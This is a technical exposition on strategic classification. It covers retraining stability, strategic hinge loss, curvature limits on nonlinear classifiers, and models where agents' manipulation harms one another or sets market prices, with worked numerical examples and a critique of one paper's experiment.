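Suppose two learners start from different classifiers and each retrains once. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the new classifiers are at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as far apart as the old ones. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, this factor is below 1, so every round brings the classifiers closer together, and retraining converges on a single stable classifier from any starting point. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining can go back and forth forever. Logistic loss alone does not meet the convexity condition because it flattens at high scores, so Perdomo and colleagues add a penalty on large weights.

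The condition guarantees that retraining converges, but retraining may converge without it. In their credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues also tested a version that takes only one small training step per deployment. It converged at low sensitivities, even though none of the sensitivities tested met their theory's condition for this version.

A stable classifier may not be the best one. In the books example, retraining stops at a cut-off of about 125, although 150 would be best. In the example with two bell curves, the shortfall depends on cost. When agents want only acceptance, retraining raises the cut-off from 0 and always stops at $m/2$, halfway to the best cut-off, because the agents bunched at $m/2$ include equal numbers of good and bad agents.

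| Cost per unit, $c$ | Trained once on honest reports | Retrained until it settles | Best cut-off under manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.2% | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.9% | 73.9% | 84.1% |

Retraining has the same effect here as doubling the manipulation cost for a non-strategic classifier. It recovers most of the lost accuracy when little was lost, and a smaller share when much was lost. Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound that follows the same pattern for smoother loss functions. The distance between the stable and the best classifier is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss function changes with the data. This bound is strong when agents react weakly, but it isn't very informative when they react strongly.

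*Outside the Echo Chamber* shows that if $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$, retraining always converges, but the stable point it reaches may be the worst choice available. Suppose the learner picks one number $\theta$, the loss is $\theta^2/2 - z\theta$, and the data respond according to $z = 0.75\theta$. Each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so $\theta$ converges to 0. The loss after deployment is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0. This loss is abstract, not that of a realistic classifier, but it meets all the conditions for convergence.

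Recent theory has made stability easier to reach. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo proved in 2026 that learners can reach approximate stability, however the data change in response, by choosing at random among all the classifiers they have used so far. The classifiers must come from a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average loss ends up close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The resulting stable mixture is not necessarily the best one, for the same reason that a single stable classifier isn't.

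### Why a linear boundary only needs to shift

With a linear classifier and a cost based on distance, the learner can predict the effect of manipulation without simulating individual agents. Agents who want acceptance take the shortest route to the boundary. Because the boundary is flat, these routes are all parallel and the longest one worth taking has the same length $m$ everywhere, so the agents who get in by moving form a band of constant width along the boundary. The classifier therefore makes the same decisions on manipulated data as it would on honest data if its boundary were shifted a distance $m$ into the rejection region.

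Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's result, described earlier, is that a suitable shift preserves every decision of an honest classifier. Conversely, for any linear classifier used under manipulation, some linear classifier does equally well on honest data. The best linear classifier on honest data, once shifted, is therefore also the best linear classifier under manipulation. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves that the shifted classifier is also the best linear one when each feature has its own cost, provided that the chance of a good label never falls as some weighted sum of the features rises.

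The shift is easy to lose in training, however. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) examines the effect of putting manipulated reports into the ordinary hinge loss. Hinge loss favours classifiers that leave a wide margin between the boundary and the nearest cases. But agents who manipulate stop exactly at the boundary, so any classifier that makes even one agent move has a margin of zero, and margins no longer distinguish good classifiers from bad ones. The problem is milder with SERM's smooth agents, because they do not all stop exactly at the boundary.

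Levanon and Rosenfeld's solution is to measure the margin from the true features and add the largest rise in score that an agent can afford. With straight-line distance this *strategic hinge* loss is

$$\max\{0,\; 1 - y\,(f(x) + m\|\omega\|)\}.$$

The formula contains no predicted report, so training needs no inner loop. In the bell-curve example at $c = 1$, the ordinary hinge loss on manipulated reports is lower at a cut-off of 0 than at the more accurate cut-off of 1. The strategic hinge loss ranks them correctly, with a loss of 0.58 at the cut-off of 0 and 0.40 at the cut-off of 1. In Levanon and Rosenfeld's tests on easy synthetic data, both losses led to nearly the best possible accuracy, but the strategic hinge needed fewer examples. On harder data, the ordinary hinge fell short even with all the examples.

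If the learner knows $m$, all agents share it, and the constant $b$ can take any value without a penalty, then $b$ can absorb the extra term in the strategic hinge. Minimising the strategic hinge therefore gives the same classifier as training with the ordinary hinge on honest data and then shifting the boundary. The more elaborate methods are useful when one of these conditions fails, for instance when some agents can move further than others.

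### Boundaries that manipulation makes impossible

When the boundary is curved, agents in different places move in different directions, and the set of agents who get in no longer has the shape that the learner published. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, work out how the shape changes. Suppose there are two features and the classifier accepts the reports inside a circle of radius $r$. Anyone within a distance $m$ of the circle can get in, so the accepted agents fill a circle of radius $r + m$. The *curvature* of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, so it falls from $\kappa = 1/r$ to

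$$\kappa_\Delta = \frac{1}{r+m} = \frac{\kappa}{1 + m\kappa}.$$

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that the same formula holds at typical points of any smooth boundary, with positive curvature where the accepted region bulges outwards. The accepted agents fill a circle of radius at least $m$, however small the published circle is, so the curvature cannot exceed $1/m$. Rejected regions shrink instead. A rejected circle of radius $r$ inside an accepted area becomes one of radius $r - m$, and disappears if $r$ is less than $m$.

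Certain sets of accepted agents are therefore impossible, whatever rule the learner publishes:

- a region small enough to fit inside a circle of radius $m$;
- a strip so narrow that all of it lies within $m$ of its edges;
- a region that bulges outwards more sharply than $1/m$;
- a region with an outward corner between straight edges, because manipulation rounds the corner off.

Suppose an aid programme is meant for households with incomes between 20,000 and 21,000, and any household can misreport its income by up to 2,000. Even if the programme accepts only reports of exactly 20,500, which is as narrow as a rule can be without rejecting everyone, every household with an income between 18,500 and 22,500 can get in.

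When agents manipulate their data, no class of classifiers can approximate every boundary, so neural networks lose one of their main attractions, which is that a large enough network can do this. In an extreme case, every good agent has one bad agent slightly above it and one slightly below it on a single feature, all well within $m$ of each other. A flexible classifier could separate them perfectly on honest data. But any report that gets a good agent accepted is also within reach of at least one of its bad neighbours, so accepting a good agent always means accepting a bad one. No classifier can do better than rejecting everyone, which is right two-thirds of the time.

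Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also estimated the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach on samples from two bell curves when agents manipulate. This maximum fell further below 100% as the curves overlapped more and as agents could move further. Where the overlap was large, it was still well above the best linear classifier's accuracy, so curved boundaries remained useful. Part of the shortfall from 100% is only a lost ability to memorise the sample. Without manipulation, an unrestricted classifier can reach 100% on any finite sample by memorising it, but even the best classifier makes mistakes on new data from overlapping curves. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld suggest that losing some of this ability to memorise may even help a classifier on new data.

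## When one agent's manipulation harms another

In the models so far, an agent's gains and losses don't depend on what other applicants report. Hossain and colleagues drop this assumption. Manipulation can raise prices, as when every family buys books, and it can also become riskier as it spreads. When a few students from a high school falsely claim to be top of their class, the university may not notice, but when many do, it may audit the whole school. Similarly, a bank may dismiss a few inflated credit scores as anomalies, but many of them force it to re-examine its process, which burdens honest borrowers too.

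Economists call harm of this kind an *externality*. Let $t(x_i, x_i', x_j, x_j')$ be the harm that agent $j$ does to agent $i$, given the true and reported features of both. Agent $i$'s payoff is then

$$u_i = \underbrace{g_i\, f(x_i')}_{\text{gain}} \;-\; \underbrace{c(x_i, x_i')}_{\text{cost}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} t(x_i, x_i', x_j, x_j')}_{\text{externality}}.$$

An agent's best report now depends on the other agents' reports as well as on the classifier. Once the learner publishes a classifier, the agents therefore play a game in which they all choose their reports at the same time. Hossain and colleagues assume that the agents reach a *pure Nash equilibrium*, a set of reports from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The learner looks for the classifier with the lowest loss at the resulting equilibrium. If a classifier leads to several equilibria, the learner judges it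 by the one with the highest loss.

This requires the learner to know the externality as well as the cost, and the agents to know one another's true features. Hossain and colleagues relax the second requirement a little. They prove that an agent with mistaken beliefs about the others expects to gain little by leaving the equilibrium, as long as its mistakes are small. But they do not show that agents with mistaken beliefs would reach the equilibrium.

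### One function for all agents

A game like this may have no pure equilibrium at all. Suppose that one applicant benefits from resembling another, who benefits from standing out. Whenever one of them is satisfied, the other wants to move. Hossain and colleagues rule out such cases with three conditions:

- The cost is $\alpha$ times the squared distance between true and reported features.
- Harm is symmetric, so agent $i$ does as much harm to agent $j$ as $j$ does to $i$.
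- The total harm to each agent is a smooth, convex function of all the reports.

Because harm is symmetric, a single function can represent the incentives of all $k$ agents:

$$\Phi = \sum_{i} g_i\, f(x_i') - \sum_{i} c(x_i, x_i') - \sum_{i} \sum_{j > i} t(x_i, x_i', x_j, x_j').$$

This is the game's *potential function*. It adds up everyone's gains, subtracts everyone's costs, and subtracts the harm between each pair of agents once. When agent $i$ changes its report, the only terms that change are those in $i$'s own payoff, so the potential rises by exactly as much as agent $i$ gains. In an equilibrium, no agent can raise the potential by moving alone.

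The other two conditions make the potential strictly concave, so it has a single peak. If there were two peaks of equal height, the point halfway between them would be higher than both. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium, and the learner can find it by maximising $\Phi$ with standard convex optimisation software.

The published version by Hossain and colleagues also covers harm, such as pollution, that falls equally on everyone and isn't a sum of harms between pairs of agents. The potential function then subtracts this common harm once, and the same results hold if the harm is smooth and convex.

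### How far agents move

In their experiment, Hossain and colleagues use a harm that grows with the distance that both agents move. Let $s_i$ be agent $i$'s displacement. The total harm to agent $i$ is

$$\frac{\beta}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} (s_i + s_j)^2,$$

where $\beta$ is the intensity of the externality (in the previous section, $\beta$ was the smoothness of a loss). Dividing by $k-1$ turns the sum into an average, so the harm doesn't grow just because there are more agents. Hossain and colleagues write $\beta$ in the harm from each agent and again in the total, which taken literally would square it. The formula above counts it once.

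They compute the equilibrium numerically and give no formula for the displacement, but one follows from their model in a few steps. Suppose all agents have the same gain $g$ per point and no report reaches the limits of 0 and 1.

1. Cost and harm depend on how far an agent moves, and not on the direction. Each agent therefore moves in the direction that raises its score fastest, and a displacement of $s_i$ is worth $g\|\omega\|s_i$.
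2. One more small step adds to the gain at a rate of $g\|\omega\|$, to the cost at a rate of $2\alpha s_i$, and to the harm at a rate of $2\beta(s_i + \bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average displacement of the other agents.
3. The agent stops when the rates balance: $g\|\omega\| = 2\alpha s_i + 2\beta(s_i + \bar s)$.
4. There is only one equilibrium, and the agents differ only in their starting points, which don't appear in this equation. So they all move the same distance $s$, and $g\|\omega\| = (2\alpha + 4\beta)s$.

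The displacement is therefore

$$s = \frac{g\|\omega\|}{2\alpha + 4\beta}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{g\|\omega\|}{2\alpha} \text{ with cost alone.}$$

The externality affects the reports in the same way as raising the cost intensity from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + 2\beta$. Half of the increase comes from the agent's own movement and half from the movement of the others, which makes each step the agent takes more harmful to itself. This result doesn't depend on the number of agents, as long as there are at least two.

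With $g = 1$, $\|\omega\| = 1$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, each agent moves 1/3, but would move 1 without the externality. The next table shows two such agents who start from honest reports and take turns choosing their best response. The potential, measured from its value at honest reports, rises with every move.

| | Agent 1's displacement | Agent 2's displacement | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
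| Both honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 moves | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Agent 2 moves | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.313 |
| Agent 1 moves | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.328 |
| Agent 2 moves | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.332 |
| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

At equilibrium, each agent is 0.056 better off than if both had stayed honest, but if they could agree to move only 0.2, each would be 0.1 better off than under honesty. They move too far because each ignores the harm it does to the other. Hossain and colleagues leave the agents' welfare to future work.

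The externality also changes which classifier is best. For the two bell curves from earlier sections, with score-seeking agents, a weight of 1 and $\alpha = 0.5$, a non-strategic classifier has its cut-off at 0. A *cost-only classifier*, whose training includes the manipulation cost but no externality, has its cut-off at 1, the displacement predicted from the cost alone. A classifier that takes both into account raises its cut-off by the actual displacement and keeps an accuracy of 84.1% in every row.

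| Externality intensity, $\beta$ | Displacement | Non-strategic classifier | Cost-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.125 | 0.67 | 79.1% | 82.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 82.8% | 79.1% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 83.7% | 77.2% |

As $\beta$ rises, agents manipulate less, which helps the non-strategic classifier. The cost-only classifier gets worse because it is designed for more manipulation than occurs, so it rejects good agents. In this example, it performs worse than the non-strategic classifier once $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha/2$, so a learner who knows about the cost but not the externality can do worse than one who ignores manipulation.

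If gains differ between agents but everyone still moves, the average displacement follows the same formula with the average gain in place of $g$. The number of agents affects how widely displacements spread around that average. Suppose half of the agents gain 1.2 per point and half gain 0.8, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\|\omega\| = 1$. In a pair with one agent of each kind, the higher-gain agent moves 0.53 and the lower-gain agent moves 0.13. In a large crowd, higher-gain agents move 0.43 and lower-gain agents move 0.23.

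The harm in this experiment also has a kink at zero displacement. With cost alone, every agent moves at least a little. Here, the first step in any direction adds harm at a rate of $2\beta\bar s$, so an agent moves only if $g\|\omega\|$ is greater than that. In a pair with gains of 1 and 0.2, the first agent moves 0.5 and the second stays honest, although the second would have moved 0.2 with cost alone. The kink violates the smoothness requirement, but the equilibrium is still unique because the potential is strictly concave and the position of each agent's kink depends only on its own report.

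### Two other forms of harm

Hossain and colleagues also describe two externalities that they do not use in the experiment. The *proportional externality* represents the risk of an audit:

$$t = \frac{\beta}{k-1} \sum_{\ell} \delta_{i\ell}^2\, \delta_{j\ell}^2,$$

where $\delta_{i\ell}$ is the amount by which agent $i$ changes feature $\ell$. The harm is large only if both agents have exaggerated the same feature. Students who really are top of their class have nothing to fear from those who lie about it. The equilibrium is unique if $\beta < \alpha$.

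The *congestion externality* represents competition for the same resource:

$$t = \frac{\beta}{k-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{d} e^{-(x'_{i\ell} - x'_{j\ell})^2}.$$

Here the harm depends on how similar two agents' reports are, whether or not the reports are true. Many countries favour immigrants who promise to settle in underpopulated areas. Large numbers of applicants who make that promise, move there and soon leave can drive up housing costs for those who intended to stay. Canada has such a policy, and Hossain and colleagues cite retention rates as low as 39% in some provinces.

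These three forms of harm affect manipulation very differently. The next table gives average displacements for one feature, with equal gains, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.2$ and no limits on the reports.

| | When $g\omega = 0.2$ | When $g\omega = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 0.2 | 1 |
| Harm used in the experiment | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Proportional externality | 0.197 | 0.80 |
| Congestion externality | 0.2 | 1 |

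The harm used in the experiment lowers every displacement by the same proportion. The proportional externality hardly affects small displacements and mostly restrains large ones, since each agent's displacement $s$ solves $g\omega = 2\alpha s + 2\beta s^3$. Congestion pushes each pair of agents apart with equal and opposite force, so it spreads the reports without changing the average displacement. For example, two agents with true features of 0.4 and 0.6 and $g\omega = 0.2$ would report 0.6 and 0.8 if only cost mattered. With congestion they report about 0.44 and 0.96. Hossain and colleagues give rising book prices as their first example, but their congestion formula doesn't make manipulation less attractive overall, whereas a higher price would.

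Hossain and colleagues state that the equilibrium under congestion is unique if $\beta < \alpha/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71\alpha$. The proof appears to contain a sign error. In the matrix of second derivatives, one diagonal entry is $2u^2 + 1$, where $u$ is the difference between two reports, but differentiation gives $2u^2 - 1$. With the corrected entry, the condition for $k$ agents becomes $\beta < \alpha(k-1)/k$, which is $0.5\alpha$ for two agents, $0.67\alpha$ for three and $0.75\alpha$ for four. The published condition is therefore enough for four or more agents, but not for two or three.

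The learner may be unable to predict who will report what from the classifier and the true features, because the game can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two agents both have a true feature of 0.5, with $g\omega = 0.2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, which meets the published condition. The game then has three equilibria. In one, both agents report 0.6. In the other two, one agent reports 0.81 and the other reports 0.39.

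### Training through the equilibrium

To train a strategy-aware classifier, the learner repeatedly draws a group of $k$ training cases, computes the equilibrium reports under the current weights, measures the average loss on those reports against the true labels, and adjusts the weights. This is similar to Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, described earlier, except that the learner solves one joint problem for the whole group instead of a separate problem for each agent.

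If agent $i$ reports $x_i'$ in equilibrium, its score is $z_i = \omega \cdot x_i'$. When the weights change, the score changes for two reasons:

$$\nabla_\omega z_i = x_i' + J_i^{\top}\omega.$$

The first term is the change that would occur if the report stayed fixed. In the second, the matrix $J_i$ gives the rate at which each reported feature moves as each weight changes. It has to include the agents' reactions to one another. In the example with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, if the single weight rises by 0.1, an agent who expected the others not to move further would increase its displacement by 0.05. The others do move further, which makes each step more harmful, so the actual increase is only 0.033.

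This can reverse the direction in which the learner should adjust the weight. In an earlier example, a bad agent had a true feature of $-1.5$ and the weight was 1. With cost alone, raising the weight to 1.1 raised the agent's score from $-0.5$ to $-0.44$, so the learner should not raise the weight. With the externality, the same change lowers the score from $-1.17$ to $-1.25$, which is an improvement.

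To compute $J_i$, Hossain and colleagues start from the conditions that hold at the peak of the potential. For each reported feature, either the slope of the potential is zero, or the report is at a limit of 0 or 1 and the agent would like to go beyond it. When the weights change slightly, the reports must change so that these conditions still hold, which determines the reports' rate of change.

Hossain and colleagues prove that the gradient exists except possibly when a report lies exactly at a limit and the agent has no wish to go further. Suppose an agent has a true feature of 0.5 and, with cost alone, wants to raise it by the weight $w$. Its report rises one for one with the weight until $w = 0.5$, then stays at the upper limit of 1. At exactly $w = 0.5$ the two rates differ, so there is no single gradient. Training rarely lands on such a point. The theorem also assumes a smooth potential,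 so it doesn't strictly cover the harm used in the experiment when some agents stay honest.

Even with a gradient, training may not find the best classifier. The loss is generally not convex in the weights, so gradient descent can stop at a local minimum.

### When the classifier sets the price

Hossain and colleagues take the cost and the externality as given. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (Sommer, Hikri and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where the classifier creates the costs. For example, if universities give more weight to a standardised test, demand for preparation courses rises and their sellers can charge more.

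In their model, each feature has one seller with unlimited supply, and each agent has a budget $b$ and wants to be accepted. Agents can buy features but not sell them. A rejected agent needs a certain number of extra points and buys whichever feature has the lowest price per point, so a seller who charges more per point than the others sells nothing. Sommer and colleagues assume that the sellers coordinate instead of undercutting each other until prices collapse. All features then cost the same per point, which makes prices proportional to the classifier's weights and leaves only the overall price level $\rho$ to be found.

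The sellers choose the price level that brings in the most revenue. At that level, at least one agent spends its whole budget, since otherwise the sellers could charge slightly more without losing a customer. The learner therefore has to check only one candidate price per agent. Suppose three applicants need 1, 2 and 3 more points, and each can spend 1.

| Price per point | Who buys | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
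| 1 | The applicant who needs 1 point | 1 |
| 1/2 | Those who need 1 or 2 points | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | All three | 2 |

The sellers charge 1/3 per point, and all three applicants get in. The applicants help one another, because without the other two, the one who needs one point would have to pay 1 for it. If the university raises its bar by 10 points, the applicants need 11, 12 and 13 points. The sellers' best price falls to 1/13 per point, and all three get in again. Raising the bar worked well when costs were fixed, but here the falling price cancels it out.

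Sommer and colleagues simulated many distributions of demand and found that in most cases over 95% of the agents who would have been rejected got accepted by manipulating their data. For one pair of cleanly separated classes with equal budgets, no threshold gave an accuracy above 55%.

A classifier can still be accurate in such a market if good agents have more money than bad ones. In the example with the higher bar, suppose the applicant who needs 11 points is the only good one and has a budget of 5. The sellers can earn 5 by charging about 0.45 per point and selling only to this applicant, but only 2.77 by selling to all three. They therefore keep the price high, and the two bad applicants are priced out.

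In an extreme case, a classifier can be more accurate if it ignores the informative feature. Sommer and colleagues built data in which one feature separated the classes and the other was unrelated to them, and gave good agents five times the budget of bad ones. A classifier that used only the informative feature reached at most 29% accuracy under market prices, because it could not keep out most of the bad agents. One that used only the uninformative feature reached 96%. It in effect sorted agents by wealth, so its accuracy depended on the assumption that good agents are wealthier.

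To train on market prices, Sommer and colleagues adapt the strategic hinge loss described earlier. Instead of using the same maximum distance for everyone, they let each agent move up to $b/\rho$, the amount it can afford, and the learner updates $\rho$ along with the classifier. They tested this on census data by predicting income, with capital gains as the budget and a simulated market. The market-aware classifier clearly outperformed a non-strategic one. It also outperformed a strategic one trained on fixed prices when the largest budget was at least 16 times the smallest, but the fixed-price classifier did better at ratios of 8 or less. At those lower ratios, the market-aware classifier was accurate on its training data, so Sommer and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the prices in that sample.

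In the model of *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), a classifier's criteria also affect the range of costs that agents may face later, and the learner takes this into account when choosing the first classifier.

### Networks and imitation

Agents can also affect one another through the decision itself. Eilat, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Classification with Graph Neural Networks*, study classifiers that judge each user partly by the features of the people they are linked to in a social network. Suppose that two linked applicants want to be accepted, each can move their feature by at most 1, and each one's score is their own feature plus half of the other's. Acceptance requires a score of at least 0, and their true features are $-0.4$ and $-1$. The second applicant would need to move 1.2, which is too far. But the first needs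 to move only 0.9, to 0.5, and the second can then be accepted by moving 0.75, so the first applicant's manipulation makes the second's possible. If the second applicant's feature were $-2$, neither could be accepted, and the link would protect the classifier. Eilat and colleagues find that links can either help or hurt the classifier.

Their agents respond over a series of rounds, each considering only the current state, whereas Hossain and colleagues look for an equilibrium. Hossain and colleagues also connect agents differently. An agent's score depends only on its own report, and other agents affect only what it has to give up or suffer.

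In a third kind of model, agents learn from one another. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from *individual fairness*, the requirement that similar people get similar decisions. An applicant who knows this rule can find an accepted person with a similar profile and copy enough of it to count as similar. Each agent sees only some of the accepted people, usually those closest to it, and an agent who sees none stays honest. During training, the method simulates this copying and randomly replaces a fifth of the people each agent sees, so that the classifier does not depend on exactly who sees whom.

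Lv and colleagues compared two linear classifiers with the same costs and fairness penalty. One was trained for agents that respond independently, and the other for agents that imitate. When agents imitated, the first classifier's accuracy typically fell by 2 to 4 points. On a fraud detection task with simulated mobile payments, its accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 86.1% for the second. The test favoured the second classifier because the agents behaved as its training assumed, but it also did better when half of the agents imitated and half responded independently.

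Lv and colleagues also report that imitators got past the classifier more often than independent agents did. This is surprising, because an independent agent who knows the classifier can choose any report that an imitator can. The definitions may partly explain the result. As Lv and colleagues write the rule, an agent who sees an accepted person must move close to one, even if the move costs more than acceptance is worth, whereas an independent agent can always stay where it is.

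## The experiment that varies cost, externality and number of agents

Hossain and colleagues test their method on simulated agents who respond to the classifier and to one another. They generate two-class data with the Python library scikit-learn and train a linear classifier on it in three ways. They then measure each classifier's loss on the reports that agents choose in equilibrium, for different cost intensities $\alpha$, externality intensities $\beta$ and group sizes $k$.

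### How the experiment works

The harm between agents is the one that grows with the distance both of them move, and the strategy-aware classifier learns from equilibrium reports by the method in the previous section. After each *epoch*, or pass through the training data, Hossain and colleagues draw groups of $k$ agents from the validation set, compute the equilibrium and measure the loss again. The two other classifiers face the same test. This gives four curves, which differ in the reports behind them:

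| Curve | Reports used to train the classifier | Reports used to measure the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-aware, training | Equilibrium under cost and externality | The same |
| Strategy-aware, validation | Equilibrium under cost and externality | Equilibrium reports of new agents |
| Non-strategic | Honest | Equilibrium reports of new agents |
| Cost-only | Best responses to the cost alone | Equilibrium reports of new agents |

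Each curve is an average over 15 random datasets, with a 90% confidence interval. With 15 datasets, the interval extends a little under half a standard deviation on either side of the average, so the experiment can miss differences that are small compared with the variation between datasets.

Hossain and colleagues plot the losses and describe the trends but don't give numerical values. Their description also omits the size of the datasets, the number of features and the gain $g$ that agents get from each point of score. Agents respond to the ratio of gain to cost, so an $\alpha$ of 1 is a strong deterrent if $g$ is 0.1 and a weak one if $g$ is 10.

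The classifier returns the probability that an agent is good, which is an S-shaped function of the score. The agents probably maximise the score itself, because cvxpylayers, the software that computes the equilibrium, handles only convex problems, and an S-shaped gain would make the problem non-convex.

### The reported results

The strategy-aware classifier's training and validation losses fall together, so what it learns from one set of agents carries over to others. The gap between the two losses seems to shrink as cost and externality increase, for reasons examined in the next section. The training and validation agents come from the same source and follow the same model of behaviour, so the experiment doesn't test whether the classifier works on agents who behave differently.

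Hossain and colleagues train the non-strategic classifier "to optimality" on honest reports, but it does poorly in nearly all configurations. It improves as cost and externality get stronger. It also improves as $k$ grows, which they find less intuitive.

The cost-only classifier does worse than the strategy-aware one. The gap is small when the cost and externality intensities are both low and larger when both are high. The number of agents makes no meaningful difference.

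Hossain and colleagues attribute the non-strategic classifier's improvement to the agents' incentives, since agents stay closer to their true features when manipulation is more costly and does more harm. The displacement formula from the previous section, $g\|\omega\|/(2\alpha+4\beta)$, supports this. It also implies that if all agents have the same gain, the distance they move depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only through the sum $\alpha + 2\beta$. The non-strategic and strategy-aware classifiers should then each have the same loss at $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ as at $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.75$. The cost-only classifier's loss should differ between the two, because its learner would overestimate the displacement by a factor of 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

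### Why training to optimality makes manipulation worse

Displacement also grows with the length of the weights, and training on honest data tends to make the weights long. Longer weights make the classifier more confident in all its decisions, which lowers the logistic loss as long as the gain on correct decisions exceeds the added penalty on wrong ones. For the two bell curves used in earlier sections, with means of $-1$ and $1$ and a variance of 1, the best weight on honest data is 2. Earlier examples used a weight of 1, which gives the same decisions on honest data but half the displacement.

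The weights get even larger when features must lie between 0 and 1, as in Hossain and colleagues' model. Nearly all agents in the bell-curve example have features between $-4$ and 4. Rescaling this range to run from 0 to 1 multiplies the best weight by 8, to 16. With $g = 1$ and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, agents would like to move $16/6$, or about 2.7 times the range, so every agent reports the maximum. Limiting the move to a tenth of the range would require $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to both be about 27.

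If a linear classifier can separate the honest data perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimum. Doubling all the weights and the constant always lowers it, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. Suppose that bad agents have a feature of 0.25 and good agents 0.5, and that the learner sets the cut-off halfway between them, at 0.375. With a weight of 12, the average loss on honest reports is 0.20. If training continues until the weight is 24, with the same cut-off, that loss falls to 0.05. But if manipulation is so easy that everyone reports 1 in deployment, the same increase in weight raises the average loss there from 3.75 to 7.5.

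The height of the non-strategic curve at low intensity therefore depends partly on how long the learner trained and on any penalty on large weights. These factors don't affect the direction of the trend, but they make the size of the loss hard to interpret.

Unless limits on the features prevent it, a strategy-aware learner can subtract the same amount from every score, as in earlier examples, instead of using smaller weights. This requires a constant in the score. Hossain and colleagues write the score as $\omega \cdot x$, with no constant, and do not state whether the classifier in the experiment had one. Without one, a learner has to compensate through the weights.

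### An example with all three classifiers

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Half of the agents are bad, with a true feature of 0.25, and the other half are good, with a true feature of 0.5. Reports must lie between 0 and 1. The gain is $g = 1$, groups are large, and the cost and the externality have the same intensity, $\alpha = \beta$. The learner minimises logistic loss and can choose any constant and a weight of at most 12. The generalisation theorem of Hossain and colleagues also assumes an upper limit on the length of the weight vector.

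The non-strategic learner uses the maximum weight of 12, since the honest data are separable. The strategy-aware learner takes into account that a larger weight puts the two classes' scores further apart but also makes agents move further. Once good agents reach the maximum of 1, any further movement only lets bad agents catch up with them. The best weight therefore moves good agents by 0.5, just enough to reach 1. By the displacement formula, this weight is $0.5 \times (2\alpha + 4\beta) = 3\alpha$, or 12 if that is smaller.

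The cost-only learner sets its weight in the same way but leaves out the externality, which gives $0.5 \times 2\alpha = \alpha$, again up to 12. The agents move only a third as far as this learner predicts.

| Intensity, $\alpha = \beta$ | Strategy-aware loss | Cost-only loss | Non-strategic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 3.75 |
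| 4 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 1.29 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 48 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The non-strategic column matches the reported trend. The loss is very high at low intensity, stays level while every agent reports the maximum, and then falls towards the strategy-aware loss.

The strategy-aware classifier also does badly at low intensity. At an intensity of 0.5, its loss is only slightly below the 0.69 that a classifier would get by giving every agent a 50% chance of being good. The learner has to use a small weight to stop agents from crowding at the maximum, and small weights give scores close to zero. When manipulation is easy, a large gap between the strategy-aware and non-strategic curves can therefore come mostly from the non-strategic classifier's confident mistakes.

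### Why the cost-only classifier falls behind at high intensity

Hossain and colleagues suggest that the cost-only classifier does relatively badly at high intensity because its training anticipates more extreme misreporting than actually occurs. The classifier does overestimate misreporting, but the displacement formula implies that this error should shrink if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow together. With a fixed weight of 1 and $g = 1$, the cost-only learner predicts a displacement of $1/(2\alpha)$, and the actual one is $1/(6\alpha)$. The difference, $1/(3\alpha)$, halves whenever the intensities double, while the ratio of predicted to actual displacement stays at 3.

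The limits on the features can reverse this trend at low intensities. Suppose that all agents start at 0.5 and the weight is 1. At an intensity of 0.25, the cost-only learner predicts that everyone will report the maximum of 1, and everyone does. At an intensity of 1, the learner still predicts 1, but the agents report 0.67. At an intensity of 4, the learner predicts 0.63 and the agents report 0.54. The error therefore rises from 0 to 0.33 and then falls to 0.08.

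This fits Hossain and colleagues' remark that agents are fairly free to misreport at low intensity and that both kinds of training capture this. But it can explain a widening gap only until agents stop reaching the maximum in the learner's prediction.

Because the learner chooses the weights, the cost-only classifier's disadvantage compared with the strategy-aware one grows over a wider range of cost intensities. In the example with three classifiers, the cost-only learner raises the weight in proportion to the cost, so the predicted displacement stays at 0.5 and the actual one at 0.17 for all intensities up to 12. The error in the reports is therefore constant, but its effect on the scores grows with the weight. It lowers every score by 0.33 at an intensity of 1 and by 4 at 12, and the disadvantage grows from about 0.1 to about 1.1. Above 12, the weight can't grow any further, and the disadvantage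 shrinks as the simple formula predicts.

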